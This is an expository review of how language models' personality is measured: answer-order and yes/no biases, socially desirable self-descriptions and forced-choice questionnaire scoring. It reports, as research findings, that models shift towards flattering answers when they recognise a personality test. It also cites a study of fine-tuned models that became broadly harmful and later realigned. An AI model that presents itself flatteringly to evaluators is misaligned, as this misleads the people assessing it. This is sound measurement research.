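Behavioural tasks can have the same problem, even though the model makes decisions instead of describing itself. In a lottery task, for example, a model that always chooses a risky option B over a safe option A looks fond of risk, but it may only prefer B's label or position. Swapping the options in some problems separates these explanations, as reverse keying does in questionnaires. When the risky option is A, a risk-loving model should switch to A, whereas a model that prefers the label or position will choose B again.

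Meyer and colleagues found that reliability on these tasks collapsed when the options were balanced, as it did on the questionnaires. In one of the two choice tasks in the profile comparison, however, the position of the options depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a model that treats losses differently from gains could look biased towards a position.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) had already found this kind of bias in survey answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, they put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire, to 43 models and recorded the probability of each answer letter. All the models substantially favoured "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the answers to remove this bias, models without instruction training gave nearly the same probability to every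 answer, showing little sign of any opinion. Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question.

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that labels have a similar influence on answers to personality items in 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The team varied the persona, its wording, the task instruction, the item wording and the option symbols. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the persona did. These models are small, and Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest current models are less affected.

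### Do models prefer "yes" or "no"?

The best-known directional bias in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements whatever they claim. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for it in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, by having them classify legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of a question offered two answers, such as "Valid" or "Void", while other versions asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

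In English, rewording the neutral question as a plain yes/no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%. The "agree" version also produced more negative answers in every model. Braun concluded that the models tend to answer "no" whether the word expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and he cautions that texts from other domains might give different results.

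The weak point in this conclusion is that Braun compared the number of "no" answers in the "disagree" version with how often the model chose the second option in the neutral version. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, which is the first option. A consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one of the two opposed questions, so its two shares of "yes" answers should add to 100%. Braun's published counts for the 3,394 English texts give the following shares.

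| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

On this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. The neutral question named one option first, and the models chose that option in 52% to 88% of cases, perhaps partly because of its position. This may have made them look more inclined to answer "no" than they were. Braun's data show that the models contradict themselves when the question changes, but they don't establish a general preference for "no".

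There is better evidence that models lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports that the models tested, apart from GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" regardless of how the question described the same action, while the 490 human participants did not.

A model that leans toward one answer on yes/no questions may prefer the word "no", the option in a certain position, or the act of denying something, and a single yes/no question can't separate these causes. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them by independently varying the question (approve or oppose), the order of the options and the labels. The study collected 1.35 million answers from ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas and measured each preference on a scale from −1 to +1.

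Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had an overall bias of −0.91 towards "no", of which −0.70 was due to the word and −0.21 to a preference for the last option. With the neutral labels A and B, its preference for affirming or denying was close to zero. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no overall bias in the yes/no format (−0.08), but with neutral labels it preferred the affirmative answer by +0.42. Swapping only the order of "yes" and "no" would have missed this bias, which was Luna's largest.

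The remedy for this bias depends on its cause. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the rating scale for half of the items, which nobody has tested yet. Reversing it for all items made no difference, as one would expect, because the bias still affected every item in the same way. Reversing it for half should cancel out a preference for a position or for high numbers. But a model that tends to agree with statements would still agree with them when the labels are reversed, and only reverse-keyed items would reveal this tendency.

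### A profile can be real even if differences between models are not

The figure of 81% to 90% is bias's share of the variation between models, not its share of any one model's answers. Suppose two models have agreeableness levels of 4.2 and 4.3 and biases of −0.5 and +0.5. Bias accounts for 99% of the variation between them, yet both are clearly agreeable. Training that pushes all models towards the same character would shrink the differences in the trait and so increase bias's share, even if no model became more biased.

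The 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested do not fit this argument well as a group, because their trait estimates cluster near the midpoint on all five traits. But most are open models, many of them small, and the argument may apply better to the proprietary ones.

Balanced instruments also reduce the bias in the score itself. When 40% to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed, at most a fifth of the bias gets into an IPIP-NEO score. For the model with a neuroticism trait of 3.3 and a bias of +0.9, that shifts the score by less than 0.2. The case against published profiles is therefore strongest for unbalanced questionnaires and for rankings of models whose trait levels barely differ.

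Huang's study of moral dilemmas shows that a single model's judgment can be measurable despite a large bias. The models answered yes/no questions and also rated each course of action on scales that differed in length, direction and wording. Averaging these ratings gave a position on each dilemma between −1 and +1. The typical spread between equivalent versions of the rating task was only 0.10 to 0.21, while biases in the yes/no format reached 0.9. When the models stated their decisions in free text and another model transcribed them, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the averaged ratings. Personality items could be harder, because a model can decide a moral dilemma without having a body or a social life.

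### Reproducible answers do not settle the question

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Meyer and colleagues. Shao, Tao and colleagues gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 items, in Chinese and English, five times each. Repeated profiles of the same model were much more alike than profiles of different models. A classifier trained on four rounds identified the model behind a fifth-round profile in 81% to 83% of cases, compared with 11% for random guessing. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it still reached up to 78%.

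This is good evidence that models have stable, recognisable ways of answering. It cannot show that the stable part is a trait, because both the trait and the bias stay the same across rounds in the response equation. Meyer and colleagues found that the direction and size of the bias are stable within a model. For example, a model that always answers 4 is perfectly reproducible and easy to tell apart from one that always answers 2.

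Shao and colleagues asked up to five times for a valid answer and recorded the item as unanswered if none came. This happened for 13% of items overall and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern of unanswered items alone was enough to identify the model in 67% to 78% of cases. This pattern is a stable characteristic of a model, but it does not measure a trait such as extraversion.

Most of the nine models scored high on agreeableness, emotional stability and impartial concern for others, and low on dominance and sadism. A bias toward one end of the scale could explain some of this, because a model that mildly disagrees with every item gets a fairly high score for emotional stability. But the same bias on every item would not easily produce high scores on some instruments and low scores on others, so the content of the items probably matters too. Answers that make the model look good would produce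 the same pattern, and reverse-keyed items cannot detect them.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tried to isolate differences between models that depend on the content being rated. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, moral or masculine each word seemed, five times per word. The researchers divided the variation in the ratings into four parts: what all models agree on about a word, a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, differences between models that are specific to a word, and noise. The word-specific differences accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for whether a word is positive or negative to 34% for its association with gender. A model's deviations on one quality were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other qualities than from other models' deviations.

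Wulff also co-wrote the 56-model study, and the two results are compatible, because models can differ in how they judge specific content even if a questionnaire mostly measures their bias. The 16.9% may still include some response style. The analysis removes a constant shift, but a model that uses the extremes of the scale more than others would rate high words higher and low words lower, and the analysis would count this as the model's particular view of each word.

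Shao and colleagues have released their raw answers to the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, so anyone can calculate each of their nine models' separate means for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Nine models are too few to estimate the correlation between the two means precisely, but comparing each model's trait and bias estimates across two languages and five rounds would show whether the model is recognisable by its trait or by its bias.

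## Socially desirable answers on rating scales

Socially desirable responding depends on what the item says, unlike a directional bias. The respondent leans towards whichever answer sounds good, which on the Big Five means higher openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower neuroticism. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edwards, who in 1953 described a link between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely they are to claim it.

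Reverse-keyed items cannot detect this distortion. The model in the earlier example had a neuroticism trait of 3.3 and a bias of +0.9. If it also shifts its answers half a point towards calm, its forward-keyed average falls from 4.2 to 3.7 and its reverse-keyed average rises from 3.6 to 4.1. The bias estimate stays at +0.9, but the trait estimate falls to 2.8, as it would if the model had become calmer.

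Meyer and colleagues point out that socially desirable answers would appear in their analysis as trait variance. But they measured differences between models, so if all 56 models leaned towards the calm answer by the same amount, only the average would move. The trait estimates lay close to the midpoint, which suggests little bias of this kind. However, each chat contained only one item, and an earlier experiment had found that models describe themselves much more modestly under that condition.

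### One question at a time, or twenty

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence that language models give socially desirable answers in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, later published in PNAS Nexus. They gave 100 IPIP items with a five-point scale to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They split the questionnaire into batches, varying the batch size, and opened a new session for each batch so the model saw only the items in that batch. The instructions resembled those for human participants, with an added request for exactly one number per item.

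GPT-4's scores changed as follows when the batch grew from one item to 20.

| Trait | 1 item per session | 20 items per session | Shift towards the desirable end, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |

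GPT-4's answers shifted by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations between one item and 20, enough to take an average person to about the 88th percentile. The other models shifted in the same direction. Between one item and ten, the shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4. (The paper's abstract reports Llama 3's 0.98 alongside GPT-4's 1.20, which is for 20 items.) Newer and larger models tended to shift more. For example, Claude 3 Opus shifted by 0.62 and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku by 0.29.

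The researchers think the models infer from the items that someone is evaluating their personality. When shown five random items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. Recognition does not closely match the shift toward flattering answers, though. Claude 3 recognised the survey about as reliably as GPT-4, but its two versions shifted far less.

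In a second, more convincing test, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and then asked it a single question. Its answers moved towards the desirable end of the scale about as far as when they asked five questions at once, so the length of the prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them in three ways and varying the temperature from 0 to 1.2 made little difference, but changing the keying did. Salecha and colleagues wrote one version of the questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and another with only reverse-keyed items. If a longer batch merely made GPT-4 more inclined to agree, neuroticism would rise along with the other traits in the first version, and the four desirable traits would fall in the second. The average shift towards the desirable end was 0.76 points with forward-keyed items and 0.37 with reverse-keyed ones,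 compared with 0.81 for the original questionnaire. Agreement alone would have reversed the shift on most traits in the reverse-keyed version, so it cannot fully explain the result.

A pull towards agreement probably does not explain the missing half either. The original questionnaire mixes positively worded and reversed items, so such a pull should have put its shift between 0.37 and 0.76, but the shift was slightly above 0.76. More likely, the model read the reversed items differently because they contained negations. The researchers also suggest that such items differ in meaning from positively worded ones.

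The psychologist Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, offered an explanation for this tendency in *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. He thinks that models' training text contained flattering self-descriptions and that training on human feedback reinforced them, although nobody taught a model how to fill in a personality survey. The experiment did not test this explanation, since it did not compare models before and after training on human feedback.

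### Newer models, and the exception of extraversion

All eight models are from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the shifts no longer describe current systems. The socially desirable profile has largely persisted, however. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, three OpenAI models completed the Big Five Inventory 20 times each. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for openness (human average 3.98), 4.69 for conscientiousness (3.55), 4.27 for agreeableness (3.66) and 2.11 for neuroticism (3.04). These scores differ from the human averages by 0.8 to 1.6 human standard deviations, always in the socially desirable direction.

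GPT-5 scored 3.10 on extraversion, and the human average is 3.18. GPT-4o scored 3.15, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 3.78. Newer models can still produce a more outgoing profile. When Okada and colleagues told nine models, including GPT-5, to make the best possible impression, all nine raised their rating-scale scores for extraversion and the other desirable traits. Without such an instruction, GPT-5 presents itself as diligent, curious, kind and calm, but no more sociable than the average person. An assistant could plausibly have that character without trying to impress anyone.

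### Flattery or character?

Okada and colleagues contrast socially desirable answers with those that reflect a respondent's true behavioural tendencies, which assumes that the respondent has such tendencies. Psychologists can usually assume this of people. The Marlowe-Crowne scale, a standard test for flattering answers, includes the statement "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Hardly anyone could honestly agree, so someone who agrees with many statements of this kind is probably describing themselves too favourably. For a chatbot that apologises and corrects itself whenever a user objects, agreement might be close to accurate.

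A language model may describe itself in socially desirable terms for two reasons. It may be biased, having learned to give flattering answers when it recognises a personality test. Or it may be accurately describing its trained character, since developers train assistants to be helpful, patient and careful.

Comparing models before and after this training helps only a little, since both explanations predict a difference. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the Big Five Inventory to six small open models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, but extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly. A general habit of flattery should have raised these two as well. The extraversion result agrees with GPT-5's, but the conscientiousness result does not. With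 only six pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Models may also differ from people in what they consider desirable. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) showed four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, every pair from a list of 32 qualities and asked which of the two a future update to them should improve. They chose honesty in 84% of its comparisons, caring towards the people they work with in 80%, and pride in 10%. Independence from other people's judgments ranked in the bottom third. A person trying to impress an interviewer would probably claim some confidence and independence too, so a bias learned from human self-presentation should look less deferential than this.

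The evidence is indirect because the models chose what to improve instead of describing themselves. Yazan notes that they may have considered their self-esteem sufficient already. Claude Sonnet 5 and one other model also reversed nearly half of their clear choices when the two options swapped places.

### Does the profile change when the test is recognisable?

A trained character should be the same whether the model sees one item or twenty, and whether or not the prompt mentions a personality survey. GPT-4's answers changed with both, which is the strongest evidence for a bias. But this does not show that its answers to single items were the honest ones. With one item per session, GPT-4's five scores lay between 2.87 and 3.64, around the middle of the scale. A model that receives "Am the life of the party" with no context may pick a noncommittal 3 because it has little to go on, and then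 answer in character once more items, or a mention of the survey, make it clear that the questions are about its personality.

A similar experiment on health questionnaires shows that the single-item condition can mislead. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini to complete questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle as a random member of the public. The models completed each questionnaire 100 times, with the items either in separate calls or all together. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the model saw the whole questionnaire. On the anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 21, GPT-4o's average fell from 13.0 to 7.6.

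The average in the general population is about 3. When GPT-4o saw the items one at a time, its answers described a severely worried public. Its answers were more realistic when it saw the full questionnaire. All 14 significant shifts moved the model's average towards the published human average. O'Malley uses those averages only as a rough guide, because the human samples differ from the vague "random member of the public" in the prompt. Even so, a change that makes answers both healthier and more realistic is weak evidence of flattery.

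O'Malley lists two other possible causes: a longer prompt may push the model into a clinical register, and a mixture of positive and negative items may even out its answers. Answers to single anxiety and depression items were also at or slightly above the middle of the scale, which is consistent with a noncommittal default. The alcohol answers do not fit such a default, since the GPT-4o models started near the bottom of the scale and the o1 models much higher. O'Malley suggests embedding the items among neutral filler questions, so that prompts with and without an evaluative purpose have the same length.

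Presenting items separately may no longer keep a model from recognizing the test. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), 21 models matched items from four well-known questionnaires to the traits they measure with an average F1 score of 0.94 out of 1. If a model can recognize a personality test from a single item and always gives flattering answers on such tests, its answers will not shift between one item and twenty, just like those of a model with a stable character.

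### Honest instructions and behaviour as a check

Another approach is to tell the model to answer honestly and use the result as a baseline. Okada and colleagues did this with invented personas rather than the models' own default answers. They assigned each model 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and compared honest answers with answers meant to impress. They argue that without known profiles, a response format could seem to reduce socially desirable answering merely by pushing every score towards the average. This is a good reason for the design, but it means the honest condition measures how faithfully a model plays an assigned persona.

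For the model's own profile, the comparison would use three prompts without a persona: one with no instruction about how to answer, one that asks for honesty and one that asks for a good impression. If the scores without an instruction matched those from the honesty prompt and differed from those from the good-impression prompt, that would favour the character explanation. This evidence would be limited because an instruction to be honest may not override a habit the model acquired in training.

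Behaviour provides a check independent of the model's self-description. If the profile is a bias, a high score for agreeableness or carefulness should predict little about what the model does, and some results support this. The models in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) endorsed thinking before acting, yet often recommended impulsive actions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites work by Ye and colleagues in which models avoided less desirable values such as hedonism when asked about them directly but revealed them when prompted indirectly.

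Han and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and giving in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems, because the researchers analysed each model separately, using runs that differed in system prompt, temperature and random variation. A model with a stable character would score nearly the same in every run, leaving little variation to link to its behaviour.

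There is also evidence that self-ratings can follow behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studies models whose behaviour had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning. The models rated statements such as "My behavior is aligned rather than misaligned" from 1 to 5. The paper reports that their self-descriptions reflected their behaviour and changed again after they were realigned through further training. A model that flattered itself on every questionnaire would have claimed to be aligned throughout. However, these statements name the quality being measured directly, whereas a model has to work out how a personality item about parties or worrying applies to a chatbot.

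## How forced-choice questionnaires are built and scored

A forced-choice questionnaire puts statements such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" into one block and asks which fits the respondent better, whereas a rating scale lets the respondent rate both highly. If the statements sound equally good, neither answer makes a better impression, so the format's claimed resistance to self-flattery depends on how researchers choose the statements for each block. The answers are also harder to score than ratings, because each one depends on two or more traits.

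### Rating how good each statement sounds

The developer first needs a score for how desirable each statement sounds. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 100 IPIP statements. The prompt asked how desirable each characteristic is "for an adult person", from 1 ("Very undesirable") to 9 ("Very desirable"). The researchers took this wording from earlier studies with human raters. Each model rated the statements 25 at a time, in a new random order in each of 30 rounds, and a statement's desirability is the average of its 60 ratings. The researchers then dropped two statements about voting, because voting depends on politics and a country's institutions as well as personality.

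The two models' ratings agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.99). Both models also rated 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ones. That is good evidence that the models' ratings reflect which traits people admire. But the check covered only single words. Also, a high correlation across the whole range from dreadful to excellent leaves room for model and human ratings to differ slightly on how two good qualities compare, and matching depends on those small differences.

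The scale also has a ceiling. Four statements in the final questionnaire, including "Respect others" and "Complete tasks successfully", scored exactly 9.00 because both models gave them the top rating all 60 times. One of the four may still sound better than another, but the ratings can't distinguish them. The two raters were also among the nine models that later answered the questionnaire, so the matching reflects their ratings and may fit the other seven less well.

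### Grouping statements into blocks

A block normally combines statements about different traits. A researcher would learn little from a choice between two forward-keyed statements about the same trait, since a respondent high on the trait agrees with both.

With 98 statements there are thousands of possible pairs, so Okada and colleagues left the selection to an optimisation program. It first found the smallest achievable value for the worst mismatch in desirability within any pair. Among the selections that reached this value, it then chose the one with the smallest sum of squared mismatches. The researchers also set conditions on the 30 pairs:

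- No statement could appear twice.
- Each trait had to appear 12 times, and each of the ten combinations of two traits three times.
- Between 40% and 60% of the pairs had to combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one.
- Within each trait, each keying direction had to make up at least 30% of the statements.

The average mismatch is 0.03 points on the nine-point scale. These four pairs show the range of mismatches, including the largest, 0.18 points.

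| First statement | Desirability | Second statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness, forward) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (neuroticism, reverse) | 9.00 |
| Believe that others have good intentions (agreeableness, forward) | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully (openness, forward) | 7.62 |
| Am the life of the party (extraversion, forward) | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy (openness, forward) | 6.45 |
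| Cut others to pieces (agreeableness, reverse) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neuroticism, forward) | 1.02 |

Research on job applicants supports close matching. Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues (2021), in *Spotting the “Ideal” Personality Response*, measured how far 436 people agreed on the ideal answer to a block. They agreed only slightly in the most closely matched blocks, and noticeably more as the matching got worse. An applicant cannot easily give the ideal answer when people disagree about what it is. But Hughes and colleagues also found that a statement's desirability changed with the job, even in closely matched blocks.

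Statements matched on how "desirable for an adult person" they are may not be matched for a language model, which may apply a different standard to itself. People may find being the life of the party and enjoying wild flights of fantasy equally attractive, for example, but a model trained as a careful assistant might take the second as a tendency to make things up. Nobody seems to have collected desirability ratings "for an AI assistant" to find out.

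Perfectly matching two statements on desirability removes that reason to prefer one, but respondents could still choose at random, answer "About the same" every time, or pick whichever statement comes first. The psychologist Bo Zhang therefore goes too far in saying that people facing two equally desirable statements "have to respond according to their true selves", as quoted in the university news release *New research points to better way to assess noncognitive abilities* (Ciciora, 2023).

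### Pairs, triplets and graded pairs

Blocks usually contain two, three or four statements. With two, the respondent picks the one that fits better. With three or more, the respondent either ranks all of them or marks only the best and worst fits. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) calls these formats PICK, RANK and MOLE (for "most" and "least"), and describes ranking three statements as a good balance between effort and information.

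Larger blocks give more information because ranking n statements settles n(n − 1)/2 comparisons between pairs. Sixty statements give 30 comparisons in pairs, 60 in triplets and 90 in blocks of four. If the respondent marks only the best and worst of four statements, this settles five of the six comparisons, and the order of the two unmarked statements remains unknown. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, consider four statements the practical limit for people because larger blocks take too much mental effort. A language model may be able to handle more, but its preference for certain positions could then affect more positions.

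Graded forced choice collects more information from each pair of statements by asking how much better one fits than the other. Ciciora reports that Zhang and two co-authors tested it on two samples totaling more than 4,000 people, using five options from "A is much more like me" to "B is much more like me". Scores were more reliable than with a plain choice between the two statements, and people found the questions easier. The researchers recommend keeping a middle option for "equally like me".

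The extra options bring back some problems of rating scales. On the seven-option scale of Okada and colleagues, 7 stands for the right-hand statement, so a model that tends to pick high numbers will seem to prefer statements on the right. A model that tends to pick extreme options will seem to have a more sharply contrasting personality than one with the same preferences that answers 3 or 5.

### Why the order within a block matters

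Forced choice removes acquiescence because respondents cannot agree with both statements, but it does not remove a preference for one position. If a model always picks the statement on the left, its answers all count as valid and are scored as if they reflected its personality.

If a questionnaire always lists two traits in the same order, a model's preference for one position can distort its scores. In the published list of Okada and colleagues' questionnaire, every pair that matches agreeableness with openness puts the agreeableness statement first. A model that saw the pairs in that order and always chose the first statement would endorse seven forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed agreeableness statements, and pass over eight forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed openness statements. It would score as slightly agreeable and rather closed-minded without having compared the statements.

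The researchers therefore randomised which statement in each pair appeared on the left, so that any preference for one side is spread over all the traits. The preference does not cancel exactly, because in 30 pairs one trait's statements will often land on the left more than half the time. This imbalance averages out over many respondents, but for a single model it adds error to the score.

Asking each pair in both orders is more informative. On the seven-point scale, let d be the respondent's preference for one statement and b its preference for the right-hand side. With that statement on the right the answer is about 4 + d + b, and with the statement on the left it is 4 − d + b. Therefore

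d = (first answer − second answer) / 2

b = (first answer + second answer) / 2 − 4

If a model answers 6 when a statement is on the right of a scale with a midpoint of 4, and 4 when the sides are swapped, it prefers the statement by one point and the right-hand side by one point. Asking in both orders takes twice as many questions, but it gives a separate estimate of the position preference. Claude Sonnet 5 often reversed its choices in Yazan's comparisons, which suggests that recent models need this check.

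### Counting choices and the loss of level

The traditional way to score a forced-choice questionnaire is to add up points for each trait. In a pair, the chosen statement adds one point to its trait's score. In a triplet, the top-ranked statement adds 2 points, the middle one 1 and the last one 0. In a block of four where respondents choose "most" and "least", the "most" statement adds 2 points, the "least" statement 0 and the other two 1 each.

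This scoring gives every respondent the same total. For example, suppose two respondents have true levels of 5, 5, 4 and 3, 3, 2 on three traits, measured on a five-point scale. They answer three pairs of forward-keyed statements, one pair for each combination of two traits, and a tie earns each trait half a point.

| | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Openness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's true levels | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
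| Q's true levels | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| P's points | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Q's points | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

P is two points higher than Q on every trait, but their scores are identical. The count shows only that both are more conscientious and agreeable than they are open, and P gets a 0 for openness despite being fairly open. Such scores are called ipsative. A researcher can use them to say that a model is more agreeable than it is open, but not that it is more agreeable than another model, which is the kind of claim most model comparisons are meant to support.

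The fixed total also distorts correlations between traits. If a questionnaire has k traits with equal variance v and the average correlation between them is r, then the variance of the total is

kv + k(k − 1)rv

Ipsative scores for k traits always add up to the same total, so the variance of that total is zero. If the scores have equal variances, the average correlation between traits must therefore be −1/(k − 1). This is −0.5 for three traits, −0.25 for five, −0.07 for 16 and −0.03 for 30, whatever the respondents are like. In people, the Big Five tend to correlate positively when neuroticism is reverse-scored as emotional stability. With that reversal, the ten correlations that Okada and colleagues took from a meta-analysis to create their personas average +0.31. For the same respondents, the correlations between five ipsative scores would have to average −0.25.

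The covariances between ipsative trait scores and any outside measure must add up to zero. A study that relates ipsative scores to the toxicity of a model's replies, for example, will find that some traits seem to increase toxicity and others seem to reduce it, even if all five traits affect it in the same direction. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) gives an example from 219 call-centre workers who completed a questionnaire on 16 work-related traits. With rating scales, every trait that correlated significantly with the workers' bonuses did so positively. With ipsative scores, flexibility (−0.21) and persuasiveness (−0.14) correlated negatively with bonuses.

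A larger sample of 610 people answered the same questionnaire, rating each statement and choosing the best and worst fit in each block. The researchers standardised the scores on each trait, then averaged each person's 16 scores. The averages from the ratings ranged from −1.56 to 1.44, so some people scored high or low on nearly every trait. The averages from the ipsative scores, which were based on the best and worst choices, ranged only from −0.13 to 0.12.

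### Thurstonian IRT, step by step

Counting choices fails because it treats a comparison as a rating. Item response theory (IRT) can instead model how a respondent makes the comparison. The version in common use, Thurstonian IRT, builds on a theory that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

It assumes that every statement has a hidden utility for the respondent, meaning how well the statement seems to fit. In the notation of Okada and colleagues, simplified a little, the utility of a statement is

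u = a × θ

where θ is the respondent's level on the statement's trait, in standard deviations from the average, and a is the strength with which the statement reflects the trait. For a reverse-keyed statement a is negative. The respondent never reports u. The answer depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

s = (u for the right statement − u for the left statement) / √2

Dividing by √2 keeps the differences on roughly the same scale as single utilities, because the difference of two independent quantities varies more than either one alone.

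Each pair then has six ordered thresholds, κ₁ to κ₆, which divide the range of s into the seven answers. The probability of an answer of k or higher, for k from 2 to 7, is

P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − κₖ₋₁))

so the further s lies above a threshold, the more likely the answer is to pass it. The probability of one particular answer is the difference between two neighbouring values.

For example, the pair from the opening section has "Worry about things" on the left and "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" on the right. If their strengths are 1 and −1, a respondent with neuroticism of +1.5 and openness of +0.5 has utilities of 1.5 for the worry statement and −0.5 for the other, so s is −2/√2, or −1.41. If the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the formula gives a 71% chance of an answer from 1 to 3 (worry fits better), 16% for a 4 and 13% for an answer from 5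 to 7.

For a plain choice there is one threshold instead of six. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares write the probability of choosing statement i, on trait A, over statement j, on trait B, as

P(i over j) = Φ((−γ + λᵢA − λⱼB) / √(ψᵢ² + ψⱼ²))

Here λ is a statement's strength, γ is the threshold, and ψ² is the variance of the part of a utility unrelated to the trait. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The model represents a ranking of three or four statements as a set of such choices.

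The formulas assume that the higher a respondent's trait level, the better a statement describes them, or the worse if the item is reverse-keyed. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give "My attention to detail is about average" as a statement that violates this assumption, since it best describes people in the middle of the trait range. Other IRT models exist for such statements.

The strengths, thresholds and trait levels are not known in advance, so software estimates them all from the full table of answers by searching for the values that make those answers most probable. The model sets the mean of the group's trait levels to 0 and their standard deviation to 1, which gives the scale a fixed origin and unit.

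### Where the absolute level comes from

The formulas alone do not recover the lost trait levels, because a change of answer in the example pair can come from either trait. The probabilities for this pair depend only on the sum of the two traits, so a respondent with neuroticism of +0.5 and openness of +1.5 would have exactly the same probabilities as the one above. For a pair of forward-keyed statements, they depend only on the difference. If a questionnaire contains both kinds of pair, the researcher can estimate the sum and the difference and calculate each trait from them.

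Suppose P and Q also compare "Make plans and stick to them" (conscientiousness, forward-keyed) with "Do not like poetry" (openness, reverse-keyed). For P, the first statement has a fit of 5 and the second has a fit of 6 − 4 = 2, so P chooses the first. For Q, the first has a fit of 3 and the second has a fit of 6 − 2 = 4, so Q chooses the second. This mixed pair therefore distinguishes P from Q, which the other three pairs did not.

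Scores that place respondents on a common scale in this way are called normative. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) simulated how well Thurstonian IRT recovers these scores, with 1,000 respondents, five traits and 60 statements. The last two columns give the average correlation between estimated and true trait levels in one simulated data set per design.

| Block size | Blocks | Comparisons | All statements forward-keyed | Mixed keying |
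|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 15 | 90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Mixing forward- and reverse-keyed statements helped at every block size, and 30 mixed pairs did better than 90 comparisons among forward-keyed statements. With only two traits and no mixed pairs, the correlation fell to about 0.35 when the traits were positively related.

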